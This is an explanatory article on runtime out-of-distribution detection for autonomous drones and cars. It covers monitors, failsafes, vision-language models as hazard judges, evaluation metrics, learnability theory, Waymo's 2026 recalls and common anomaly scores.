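# Detecting out-of-distribution failures in autonomous systems, and the use of foundation models to judge them

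## Learned controllers, runtime monitors and pretrained models

An autonomous system is a machine that acts with little or no human supervision, such as a driverless car, a delivery drone or a robot arm that folds laundry. Many of these machines depend on machine learning, in which engineers fit part of the control software to recorded examples instead of writing every rule by hand. This software can behave unreliably on an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike the data used to train it. OOD detection aims to recognise such inputs while the machine is running, early enough to switch to a safer action. Some researchers use foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and usable for many tasks, to judge whether something unusual is also dangerous.

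The example here is a drone descending towards a rooftop landing pad. The pad is usually clear, but this time another drone is parked on it or debris is burning there. The developers recorded nothing like either case while building the system.

### From sensors to motors

Engineers often divide the drone's software into a chain of parts called the autonomy stack. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a delivery drone. A perception system uses sensor readings to estimate where the drone is and what surrounds it. A prediction module forecasts how other aircraft and objects will behave, a planner chooses a course, and low-level controllers convert that course into propeller commands. As the drone approaches its landing pad, the perception system might output the positions of the pad and a passing bird, the prediction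 module might forecast the bird's likely path, and the planner might choose a descent that stays clear of it.

Cars have long used the same arrangement. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), its practical advantage is that engineers can trace a fault to one module and improve or replace that module without changing the others. Its weakness is in the connections between modules. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists compounding errors and information bottlenecks among the drawbacks. For example, if the drone's perception module passes on only the pad's coordinates, even a good planner can't account for smoke in the camera image.

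An end-to-end controller replaces the chain with a single learned mapping from observations to actions or motion plans, which engineers train on the final task. Early versions for cars mapped camera images directly to steering commands. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many current systems keep internal stages for detection, mapping and prediction, and count as end-to-end because their developers train those stages around the driving plan. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) separates monolithic networks, which have no intermediate tasks, from modular ones that developers train jointly. The difference matters for supervision because a modular stack exposes quantities with a known meaning, such as the estimated pad position, while a monolithic network exposes only its inputs, its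 outputs and many internal numbers that are hard to interpret.

### What a finite training set leaves out

In the standard set-up, engineers collect $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a correct output $y_i$, and fit a function $f$ to them. A well-built $f$ also works on average on new inputs from the same source, but it can still fail on rare ones. If a situation occurs in a fraction $p$ of landing approaches, the chance that $N$ independent approaches never include it is $(1-p)^N$. A dataset of 100,000 approaches therefore has about a 37 per cent chance of missing a situation that occurs once in 100,000 approaches.

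One such gap would hardly matter, but many can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 different hazards each occur at that rate and never together. The dataset would then lack about 370 of them, and roughly one future approach in 270 would present a hazard missing from the data. Collecting more data reduces that proportion slowly, and some situations are too dangerous or expensive to stage.

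Gaps also come in different kinds. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, start from the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers design and assure the system. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for a European car. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. Even with enough examples, the model may fail to recognise a particular sign because the training settings that gave the best overall score did not work for that sign.

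Unlike a photo classifier, a controller also influences its next inputs. Guan and colleagues describe how this makes errors compound in controllers that learn by imitating human drivers. A small deviation leads to a state that is rare in the demonstrations, where the controller does worse and makes further errors. For example, a gust might push the drone off its usual approach line. The camera then views the pad from an unfamiliar angle, the position estimate worsens, and the next correction carries the drone further off the line.

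Sinha and colleagues conclude in the 2022 paper that engineers generally cannot identify every aspect of the environment that affects a learned component, so proving safety is nearly impossible without restrictive assumptions. They therefore emphasize checking the system while it operates.

### Where a runtime monitor sits

A runtime monitor is a component that watches the system during operation and raises an alarm. It runs alongside the autonomy stack and receives copies of its signals. Hodge and colleagues want monitors to cover sensor data, context, the flow of data between parts, and the model's outputs and response time.

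*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a monitoring and planning framework whose set-up shows why the monitor may need more information than the controller. At each time step $t$, the controller uses the drone's state $x_t$, chiefly its position and velocity. The monitor also receives an observation $o_t$ of the surroundings, such as a camera image. It compares $o_t$ with nominal data, which are observations recorded in situations where the system worked reliably, and classifies it as nominal or, if it departs from those data, as an anomaly. If there is burning debris on the landing pad, the control software can still land the drone on it without breaking any limits on position or speed. That landing would be a failure because the system as a whole would have behaved unsafely, whatever its parts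 reported.

With end-to-end controllers, researchers often also monitor the proposed actions. Sentinel, a monitor presented in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether a robot controller's action plans remain consistent over time. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a forecast of a proposed action's consequences.

An alarm needs something to set in motion. Hodge and colleagues mention a call to a human operator, a safe fallback with reduced performance and, on a longer timescale, retraining. A fallback is a safe alternative action, and drones already have plenty. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for a widely used drone autopilot, ranks them by severity:

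- send a warning
- hold position
- return home
- land on the spot
- stop the motors at once
- terminate the flight by shutting off all controllers, which on a suitable aircraft can release a parachute

For most triggers, the autopilot by default first holds for a set number of seconds so that a person can notice and override it. When several triggers fire together, the autopilot takes the most severe action.

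PX4 also contains very simple monitors. On a hovering drone, the position-loss failsafe triggers if too much time has passed since the last useful measurement, or if the estimated horizontal error exceeds a limit. This works because someone knew in advance which number to check, whereas there is no ready-made number for detecting that something is wrong with the pad.

A fallback on the list can still be unsafe. Sinha and colleagues (2022) give the example of a drone that responds to a faulty object detector by landing immediately, which could bring it down on a busy road. Even a harmless diversion delays the parcel, so false alarms are also a problem.

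### Asking a model and comparing embeddings

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens $x_{0:t}$, the network computes for each token a vector that depends on the surrounding text. Such a vector is an embedding. To produce text, the program applies one more learned matrix $W$ to the last of these vectors and converts the result into probabilities for the next token:

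$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{0:t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\phi(x_{0:t})_t\big)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the network up to the embeddings, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. The program draws a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. A vision-language model (VLM) accepts images along with text and answers in text. Robotics researchers have also built vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot controllers that start from a VLM and output actions.

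An embedding model omits the text generation and returns the vector itself. Its developers train it so that items with similar meaning lie close together. CLIP, a widely used model of this type, places images and text in the same space. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $a$ and $b$,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way.

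A monitor can use a pretrained model in two ways. In the first, engineers write a prompt describing the drone's mission, the scene below it and the available fallbacks, and ask the model whether to continue or divert. A program then reads the decision from the generated text. In the second, engineers embed the nominal data before the flight and store the vectors. During the descent, the monitor embeds the current observation and measures its distance to the nearest stored vectors.

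Comparing the scene with this drone's record yields a number for how unusual the scene is. This is fast because it takes one pass through the network, while a written answer takes one pass per token. But the number does not distinguish a garden chair beside the pad from a fire on it if both are new. A written answer can distinguish them and name a fallback, but the model has no information about what this drone usually encounters unless the prompt includes it.

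Some systems add a step before the language model. In the AESOP drone experiments, an object detector that accepts free-text object names first listed the objects in the camera image, and the prompt contained that list. The language model therefore had no information about objects the detector missed. A VLM takes the image directly and avoids this particular loss.

### Zero-shot use and chain-of-thought prompting

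Engineers usually build a hazard classifier by training it on labelled pictures of hazards. This doesn't work for the hazards at issue here, which nobody has photographed on a landing pad. A zero-shot judgement is a model's answer on a task for which it received no training examples, though the prompt may still contain detailed instructions. The hope is that the model has already learned the relevant general knowledge, such as that drones should not land in fires, from pretraining on internet-scale text and images.

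Comparing embeddings occupies a middle position, because it requires examples of normal operation but none of anomalies.

Researchers can ask the zero-shot question by requesting the verdict immediately, as a single token, or by requesting written reasoning first, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. In the AESOP tests, the chain-of-thought prompt had the model consider each object, or group of related objects, in the scene before it gave an overall classification. The model generates its verdict from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can change the result. It also delays the verdict while the drone is descending.

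### CARLA

Testing these failures with real cars would be dangerous, so much of the evidence on driving comes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. A server computes the physics and renders what cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range sensor) would record, while client programs control the vehicles and the weather. A recorder can replay a run exactly, so researchers can repeat the same scene with different sensors.

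For their 2024 paper, Sinha and colleagues used CARLA scenes modelled on documented errors of self-driving perception systems, including a stop sign printed on a billboard and a truck carrying inactive traffic lights. These are semantic anomalies, unusual combinations of individually familiar things. Simulation complicated the test because the object detector sometimes labelled ordinary simulated stop signs as "images of stop signs". That label is understandable in a rendered scene, but it removes the distinction being tested between a stop sign and a picture of one.

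### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a monitor gives each landing approach a score $s$, with higher scores for more suspicious approaches, and raises an alarm when $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The table shows invented results for 1,000 approaches.

| Invented numbers | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pad hazardous | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Pad safe | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real hazards that the monitor flagged, 16/20, or 0.80. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flagged, 49/980, or 0.05. Accuracy, the share of all approaches that it classified correctly, is 0.947, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would score higher, at 0.98. Balanced accuracy corrects for the rarity of hazards by averaging the TPR and the true negative rate, which is $1-\mathrm{FPR}$. It is 0.875 for this monitor and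 0.50 for one that never raises an alarm.

Even here, only 16 of the 65 alarms are genuine. When hazards are rare, a small false positive rate is enough to make most alarms false.

Lowering $\tau$ means that milder scores also trigger an alarm. If the monitor now catches 19 of the 20 hazards and wrongly flags 196 safe approaches, the TPR is 0.95, the FPR is 0.20, and balanced accuracy is still 0.875. The operator has avoided three more bad landings but made 147 more needless diversions, a trade-off that balanced accuracy does not reflect. Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible $\tau$ gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under it (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen safe case, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

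A deployed monitor needs a threshold, and a high AUROC does not determine which one to use. Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to specify the FPR they require at a given TPR. Conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from held-out data, can bound an error rate if its assumptions hold.

A detector's error rates also depend on what counts as a positive. An alarm over an unfamiliar but harmless garden chair is a true positive if the task is to find anomalies, but a false positive if the task is to find hazards. Every anomaly in the CARLA scenes called for an intervention, so there the two tasks coincide. Sinha and colleagues tested GPT-4V, a VLM now several generations old, on these scenes with and without chain-of-thought prompting. The prompting raised balanced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.90 because it cut the FPR from 0.27 to 0.10. But it also lowered the TPR from 0.97 to 0.89, which means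 the model missed 11 per cent of the dangerous scenes instead of 3 per cent.

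## Unfamiliar input and failure are different things

Many researchers build and test monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, hoping the monitors will also catch dangerous ones. How well this works depends partly on what "out of distribution" means.

### What "out of distribution" means

Suppose a model $f$ is trained on examples $(x,y)$ from a probability distribution $P_{\text{train}}$, and the system that uses it encounters examples from $P_{\text{test}}$ in operation. A distribution shift is any difference between the two distributions. An input is out of distribution for $f$ if it does not come from $P_{\text{train}}$.

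The same image can therefore be OOD for one model and not for another. A rooftop in fog may be OOD for a position estimator trained on images from clear days, but not for an obstacle detector trained on images from all weather. The drone's landing controller was not trained on burning debris, but a VLM pretrained on internet images was probably trained on many pictures of fires.

Sinha and colleagues (2022) classify shifts by which part of the data changes. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes but the correct answer for each input, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. In a label shift, the frequency of each label, $p(y)$, changes but the distribution of inputs for each label, $p(x\mid y)$, stays the same, as when a pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians. In a concept shift, the process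 that generates the data changes. If a drone's motors slowly wear out, the same command produces a different movement, and a learned model of the drone's motion can become dangerously inaccurate even though every command looks ordinary.

According to Hodge and colleagues, covariate shifts can come from biased sampling, weather beyond what the designers anticipated, and hardware or software faults, such as a blurred camera or a module designed for Celsius that receives Fahrenheit.

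For a landing drone, it matters a great deal whether the change is in how the scene looks or in what is there. At dusk the pad looks different, but "clear" is still the right description of it. If another drone is parked on the pad and the software's only categories are "clear pad" and "bird on pad", no available answer is right. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call the arrival of a new class a semantic shift. (The name is easy to confuse with a semantic anomaly, in which each object is familiar and only the combination is unusual.)

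The two kinds of change call for different treatment. Engineers usually want a model to keep working when only the appearance changes, so they design and train vision networks to ignore such changes. Li and colleagues point out that it therefore makes little sense to rely on the same network's predictions to signal these changes. A drone that diverted every evening would be useless, so it is better to give it a model that works at dusk. For the parked drone, classifying more robustly among the same two categories doesn't help, and the system needs some way to recognise that neither fits.

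Even with these definitions, the edge of the distribution is hard to locate. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An image classifier was right on 93.7 per cent of the original test photographs. When the photographs were brightened, its accuracy fell to 80.4 per cent at a factor of 2, 55.2 per cent at a factor of 3 and 37.9 per cent at a factor of 4. None of these figures marks a point where the photographs stop being in distribution. If an engineer drew the line at a factor of 2, the monitor would reject those images even though the classifier was still right on four out of five of them.

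### The four combinations

A system can succeed or fail on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The table gives an example of each combination for the drone. The counts are invented and cover 1,000 landing approaches in which the drone always continues to the pad.

| | Landing succeeds | Landing fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Clear pad in daylight (932) | Clear pad in daylight, but the position estimate is half a metre off and the drone clips a railing (8) |
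| **Unfamiliar input** | Garden chair beside the pad (48) | Burning debris on the pad (12) |

Now suppose a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs perfectly. It raises 60 alarms, 12 of them before a failure, and misses the other 8 failures, in which the drone clips the railing. As a failure detector, it has a true positive rate of 12/20, or 0.60, and a false positive rate of 48/980, or about 0.05. Better detection of unfamiliar inputs can't improve these rates, because the monitor already makes no errors at that task.

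This is the core of the case that Guérin and colleagues make. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which it gives the correct answer $\Omega(x)$:

$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

The paper argues that a monitor should reject inputs outside $\mathcal{D}_f$, the set of inputs the model handles correctly, whereas OOD detection rejects inputs outside the training distribution. When the model generalises beyond its training data, an OOD monitor rejects correct answers and makes the system less available. When the model makes errors on ordinary inputs, the monitor lets them through and makes the system less safe. The paper's photographs include a very bright cat that the classifier still recognised and an unaltered frog that it got wrong. If an input belongs to a class the model wasn't trained on, the model can't be right, so rejecting that input is never needless,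 but the monitor still misses errors on familiar inputs.

To test whether the difference matters in practice, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three image datasets with nine OOD sets. These sets contained new classes, photographs altered by changes in brightness, blurring or pixelation, and adversarial images, which are modified to make a network fail. They tested six monitors on two network designs, for a total of 54 scenarios per monitor. They conclude that very good OOD scores can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those scores doesn't identify the one that catches errors best. They also found that a monitor works better if its developers first remove the training examples that the model misclassifies. Otherwise, the monitor learns to treat inputs that the model gets wrong as normal.

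All of this evidence comes from small images with one correct label each, so errors are easy to count. Errors are harder to define for a controller, because several descents towards the pad may be equally good, and a slightly wrong one may do no harm.

### From a component's error to the system's failure

Sinha and colleagues extend the argument to the whole robot. A drone's object detector might miss both a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed and a nearby tree, but missing the tree is much more likely to cause a collision. The consequences also depend on speed, since at high speed one missed detection can leave no time to avoid an obstacle. They conclude that checking a model's uncertainty about its inputs is an important first step, but that engineers also need to work out how that uncertainty passes through the planner and controller, and to measure it in terms of the task, for example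 by how well the drone lands.

This view also takes time into account. Image benchmarks usually treat each test picture as independent, but a drone that flies into dusk gets a long run of similar pictures. A detector that misses an obstacle in one frame out of twenty may be tolerable if the misses are scattered, but the same number of misses in a row could cause a crash. Sinha and colleagues ask how a monitor could anticipate such a run early enough to prevent a crash. The drone's own behaviour can also cause a shift. If it flew slowly and cautiously while engineers collected data on how other aircraft react to it, flying aggressively produces encounters that the data don't cover. The drone can avoid some of these by flying less aggressively in situations where it has little data.

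The burning pad is an example of the reverse case, in which every component works as specified and the system still fails. Suppose the position estimator reports the pad's location accurately, the bird tracker correctly reports no birds, and the planner returns a smooth descent that meets all its constraints. If no component is required to check the pad for fire, a monitor that checked each component against its specification would find nothing wrong. The fault is in how the task was divided into parts, and a monitor can detect it only if it has information about the drone's purpose or the outcome.

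Detectors can therefore target three different things: an unfamiliar input, a wrong output from a component, and an unsafe outcome for the system. Success at detecting one doesn't show success at detecting the others.

### Do the detectors even find unfamiliar inputs?

While Guérin and colleagues consider unfamiliarity the wrong target, Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors don't measure it. They examine methods that start with a classifier trained only on familiar classes. Some measure how far the classifier's internal features for an input lie from those for the training data, and others measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to assign. Neither number is the probability that the input came from a different source than the training data.

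In one experiment, a classifier trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95 per cent accuracy on those classes. When a feature-distance detector was tested on whether it could flag dogs, its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because training without dogs did not require the classifier to learn what distinguishes the two animals.

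A classifier can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Some photographs in ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, contain several objects, so a classifier is reasonably unsure which label to pick even though the photographs are familiar. Li and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could separate these photographs from images of new classes, and the AUROC was only about 0.6. They also tested 14 models with the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images. On average, the detectors based on uncertainty also accepted more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar images.

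Larger models reduce the problem but don't remove it. To estimate how much useful information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. On a difficult test set, even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score. A non-linear classifier might extract more from the same features, so their description of this gap as irreducible is a little too strong. Real detectors did worse than the linear classifier, in large part because they used features that were irrelevant to the comparison. Keeping only the relevant features raised the AUROC of a standard distance detector by over 10 percentage points on average, but the best selection for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse,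 so an engineer would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

They also discuss common remedies, one of which is to add an "anything else" class during training. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar because they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They note that in driving, unfamiliar inputs differ each time, so a representative set of examples is unrealistic.

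Another remedy is to measure the model's uncertainty about its own parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as engineers collect more nominal data, even though the system can still encounter unfamiliar objects. In an experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.

A third approach is to show the model outliers during training and teach it to be uncertain about them. This improved detection on most of the tests with new classes, but it cut accuracy by over 10 per cent on images whose appearance had changed, which is the kind of change a drone faces at dusk.

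It might seem more direct to estimate the density of the nominal data and flag any input where that density is low. But the odds that an input is OOD depend on two densities:

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{p(\text{nominal}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{nominal})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{OOD})}{p(\text{nominal})}$$

Nominal data give no information about $p(x\mid\text{OOD})$. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional example in which nominal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. An accurate model of the nominal data also assigns low density to values far to the left of 0, where there are almost no OOD values, so its AUROC is about 0.86. As the model's centre is moved further left, the model fits the nominal data very badly, yet its AUROC approaches 0.92, the best achievable.

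Li and colleagues want researchers to develop methods that directly estimate the probability that an input comes from a different source than the training data. Guérin and colleagues' argument implies that even a perfect estimate would only be a proxy for whether the system fails. One defence of OOD detection is that unfamiliarity matters in safety engineering even when nothing goes wrong. Hodge and colleagues explain that safety claims hold only within the operational design domain. Outside it, the evidence for safety no longer applies. On this view, an unfamiliar rooftop gives the drone good reason to slow down or look again, but only weak evidence that landing there is dangerous.

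### What nominal data alone can teach

The dependence on unknown OOD data raises the question of whether any algorithm can learn to detect it from nominal data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their conference paper of 2022, give a mathematical answer. Their algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled nominal examples and no OOD examples. It returns a rule that must classify nominal inputs correctly and detect OOD ones. They call detection learnable if

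$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}R_D(h)\Big]\le\epsilon(n),\qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0,$$

for every $D$ in a given collection. Each $D$ is a mixture of a nominal source and an OOD source, $R_D(h)$ is the expected loss of rule $h$ on that mixture, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of rules available. The algorithm must therefore come close to the best available rule on every mixture in the collection, at a rate that doesn't depend on which one it faces.

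If nominal and OOD inputs can look the same, no algorithm can in general learn the best detection rule from nominal data alone. Suppose half of all nominal approaches show a dry landing pad and half show a wet one, and half of all approaches in operation are OOD. In city A, every OOD approach has a dry-looking pad with a cracked deck underneath. In city B, every OOD approach has a wet-looking pad that is covered in ice. The best rule rejects dry-looking pads in city A and wet-looking pads in city B, and is wrong on a quarter of approaches in each. But the training data contain only nominal approaches, which look the same in both cities, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between the two rules. However many nominal approaches the engineers record, any rule it picks will be wrong on half of approaches, averaged over the two cities, which is 25 percentage points worse than using the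 best rule in each.

Fang and colleagues also prove impossibility results, under further conditions, for when nominal and OOD inputs never overlap. Their positive results require restrictions on the inputs, the rules or both. For example, with rules based on fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. They also find that detection is learnable for images when the OOD images clearly differ from the nominal ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect a universal OOD detector.

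In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reply that part of this pessimism comes from requiring one sample size to be enough for every case. They also consider a weaker requirement that lets the amount of data needed vary by case.

| Assumption | Learnable if the sample size may vary by case | Learnable with one sample size for all cases |
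|---|---|---|
| Nominal and OOD inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance $\tau$ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the nominal region has bounded size |
| No overlap, and one of the two has a suitably smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the nominal region has bounded size |
| No overlap, and the nominal region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| No overlap, convex nominal region, and nominal data with a density | Yes | No, even if the region has bounded size |

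The result in the top row is more pessimistic than that of Fang and colleagues, and it disproves one of their conjectures. But the result in the next row supports a simple method. Garov and Chaudhuri propose accepting an input only if no permitted OOD source could have produced it, given the nominal examples seen so far. With a known gap $\tau$, this means accepting everything within $\tau$ of a nominal example and rejecting everything else. As examples accumulate, they cover more of the nominal region and false alarms decline.

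So useful detectors are still possible under the theory, but they depend on assumptions that the nominal data can't confirm. An engineer can't tell from pictures of clear pads alone whether a burning pad will lie more than $\tau$ away from them. The theory also covers only which distribution an input comes from, so the garden chair and the fire are both OOD, and missing either counts as the same error.

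### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled its driving software several times in 2026. Because Waymo owns the cars, it carries out a recall by reporting a defect to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and changing the software or the conditions in which the cars operate. The reports on the spring incidents are available from NHTSA, but they are Waymo's own account.

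The flood recall covered 3,791 driving systems. On 20 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an unoccupied car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. The flood swept the car away (The Washington Times, 2026), and nobody was hurt.

An alarm about something unusual ahead would have added little here, because the software had already detected the water and responded to it, though too weakly. The word "potentially" leaves open whether perception worked and only the decision was wrong, or whether the software underestimated the depth. In the second case, slowing down was a reasonable response to a wrong estimate.

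As an interim remedy, Waymo limited when and where its cars could operate rather than relying on better detection in the moment. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. When it filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing a final remedy.

The recall over freeway construction zones covered 3,871 systems. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo attributes these events to software that wrongly prioritised other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

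Those are different faults. If the software doesn't recognise the construction zone, a monitor that flags unfamiliar or misread scenes might help. If it recognises the zone but gives more weight to another hazard, the fault lies in how it compares risks. Waymo changed both how the software recognises zones and how it compares risks, and also made the cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the new software.

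The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. By then, California had barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and the company had stopped freeway driving nationwide. The California Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Three of the cars had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a remedy.

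Another car tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. Hogan, who describes the manoeuvre in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, was confused the first time he met one, but he slowed down and stayed behind. Police cars and freeways are ordinary things for a driving system to detect, but the meaning of the weaving is harder to work out. A car that treats the police car as a slow obstacle can avoid hitting it and still do the wrong thing by trying to pass.

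The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision on 8 May at an intersection where officers were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a second-hand account of the filing, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. If that account is right, a monitor that compared each camera image with nominal data might have found nothing unusual just before the car moved, because an apparently clear intersection is a familiar sight. The relevant information was the officer's signal from a few seconds earlier. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

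All of these cases belong in the failure column of the four-way table, but outsiders can't tell which row they belong in, because Waymo hasn't made public whether its training data included flooded lanes, coned-off freeways, rolling roadblocks or officers directing traffic. In both spring reports, the company left the field for the defect's cause blank.

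## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

A monitor that accepts only inputs close to a nominal example needs a way to measure closeness. Comparing raw pixels works badly, because moving the camera a few centimetres changes almost every pixel. Most detectors therefore use a trained network's computations to produce one score $s(x)$, which should be higher for more unusual inputs.

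### Confidence and disagreement

The cheapest score comes from a classifier's own output. The classifier assigns each known class $k$ a probability $p(k\mid x)$, and the detector computes

$$s(x)=1-\max_k p(k\mid x).$$

This score rises when the classifier splits probability more evenly between the classes it knows. Suppose the drone's classifier has two classes, "clear pad" and "bird on pad". If the raw score for "clear pad" is 4 higher, that class gets a probability of 0.982, and $s$ is 0.018. Now suppose an unfamiliar object produces an internal feature vector that points in the same direction but is twice as long. The classifier's last layer is linear, so (ignoring constant terms) the gap doubles to 8 and $s$ falls to 0.0003, even though the input is further from the training data.

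A VLA that outputs its actions as tokens also assigns each token a probability $p_i$. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) tested four scores based on token probabilities, including the average of $-\log p_i$ over the tokens of an action. In simulation, on tasks the detectors' developers had used for tuning, the average AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

An ensemble uses several networks instead of one. Engineers train $M$ networks on the same data from different random starting weights and measure how far their outputs $f_m(x)$ spread around the mean output $\bar f(x)$:

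$$s(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\rVert^2$$

The networks tend to agree where the training data determine the answer, and extrapolate differently elsewhere. On a clear day, three networks might estimate that the pad is 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres away, which gives a score of 0.007. In fog, they might estimate 1.2, 2.0 and 2.8 metres, which gives a score of 0.43. But networks with the same training data can share a mistake. All three might locate a burning pad to within a few centimetres, because its outline is still visible.

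Ensembles also require a lot of computation, since every network has to run at every step. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the long-standing default, but leaves them out of its robot tests because of the computation required and because a method that needs less of it had beaten them in earlier research.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder consists of an encoder $g$, which compresses an image into a short vector, and a decoder $h$, which rebuilds the image from that vector. Engineers train both on nominal images and use the rebuilding error as the score:

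$$s(x)=\lVert x-h(g(x))\rVert^2$$

The short vector can hold only patterns that recur in the nominal images, so the decoder should rebuild anything else badly. However, a flexible autoencoder can accurately rebuild some images unlike any it was trained on.

The score also weights errors by area rather than importance. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, burning debris that covers a patch of 10 by 10 pixels adds $100\times 0.25=25$ to the score if the decoder gets each of those pixels wrong by 0.5. If the decoder instead fails to reproduce a slight darkening at dusk and gets every pixel in the image wrong by 0.1, the score is $10{,}000\times 0.01=100$, four times what the debris adds.

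### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how features normally vary together. Engineers compute a feature vector $z$ for each nominal example, then the mean $\mu$ of these vectors and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair is related. The squared distance of a new input is

$$D^2(z)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

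For an invented example, describe each moment of a descent by height and speed, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The drone slows down as it gets lower, so the two are correlated, say at 0.8:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Compare a drone that is high and fast, at $(1,1)$, with one that is low and fast, at $(-1,1)$. Both points lie 1.41 from the mean in ordinary distance. Their scores are

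$$D^2(1,1)=\frac{1-1.6+1}{0.36}\approx 1.1,\qquad D^2(-1,1)=\frac{1+1.6+1}{0.36}=10.$$

If the nominal data follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 57 per cent of nominal moments score higher than the first point and 0.7 per cent higher than the second. Separate limits on height and speed would miss the low, fast drone, because each value is only one standard deviation from its average.

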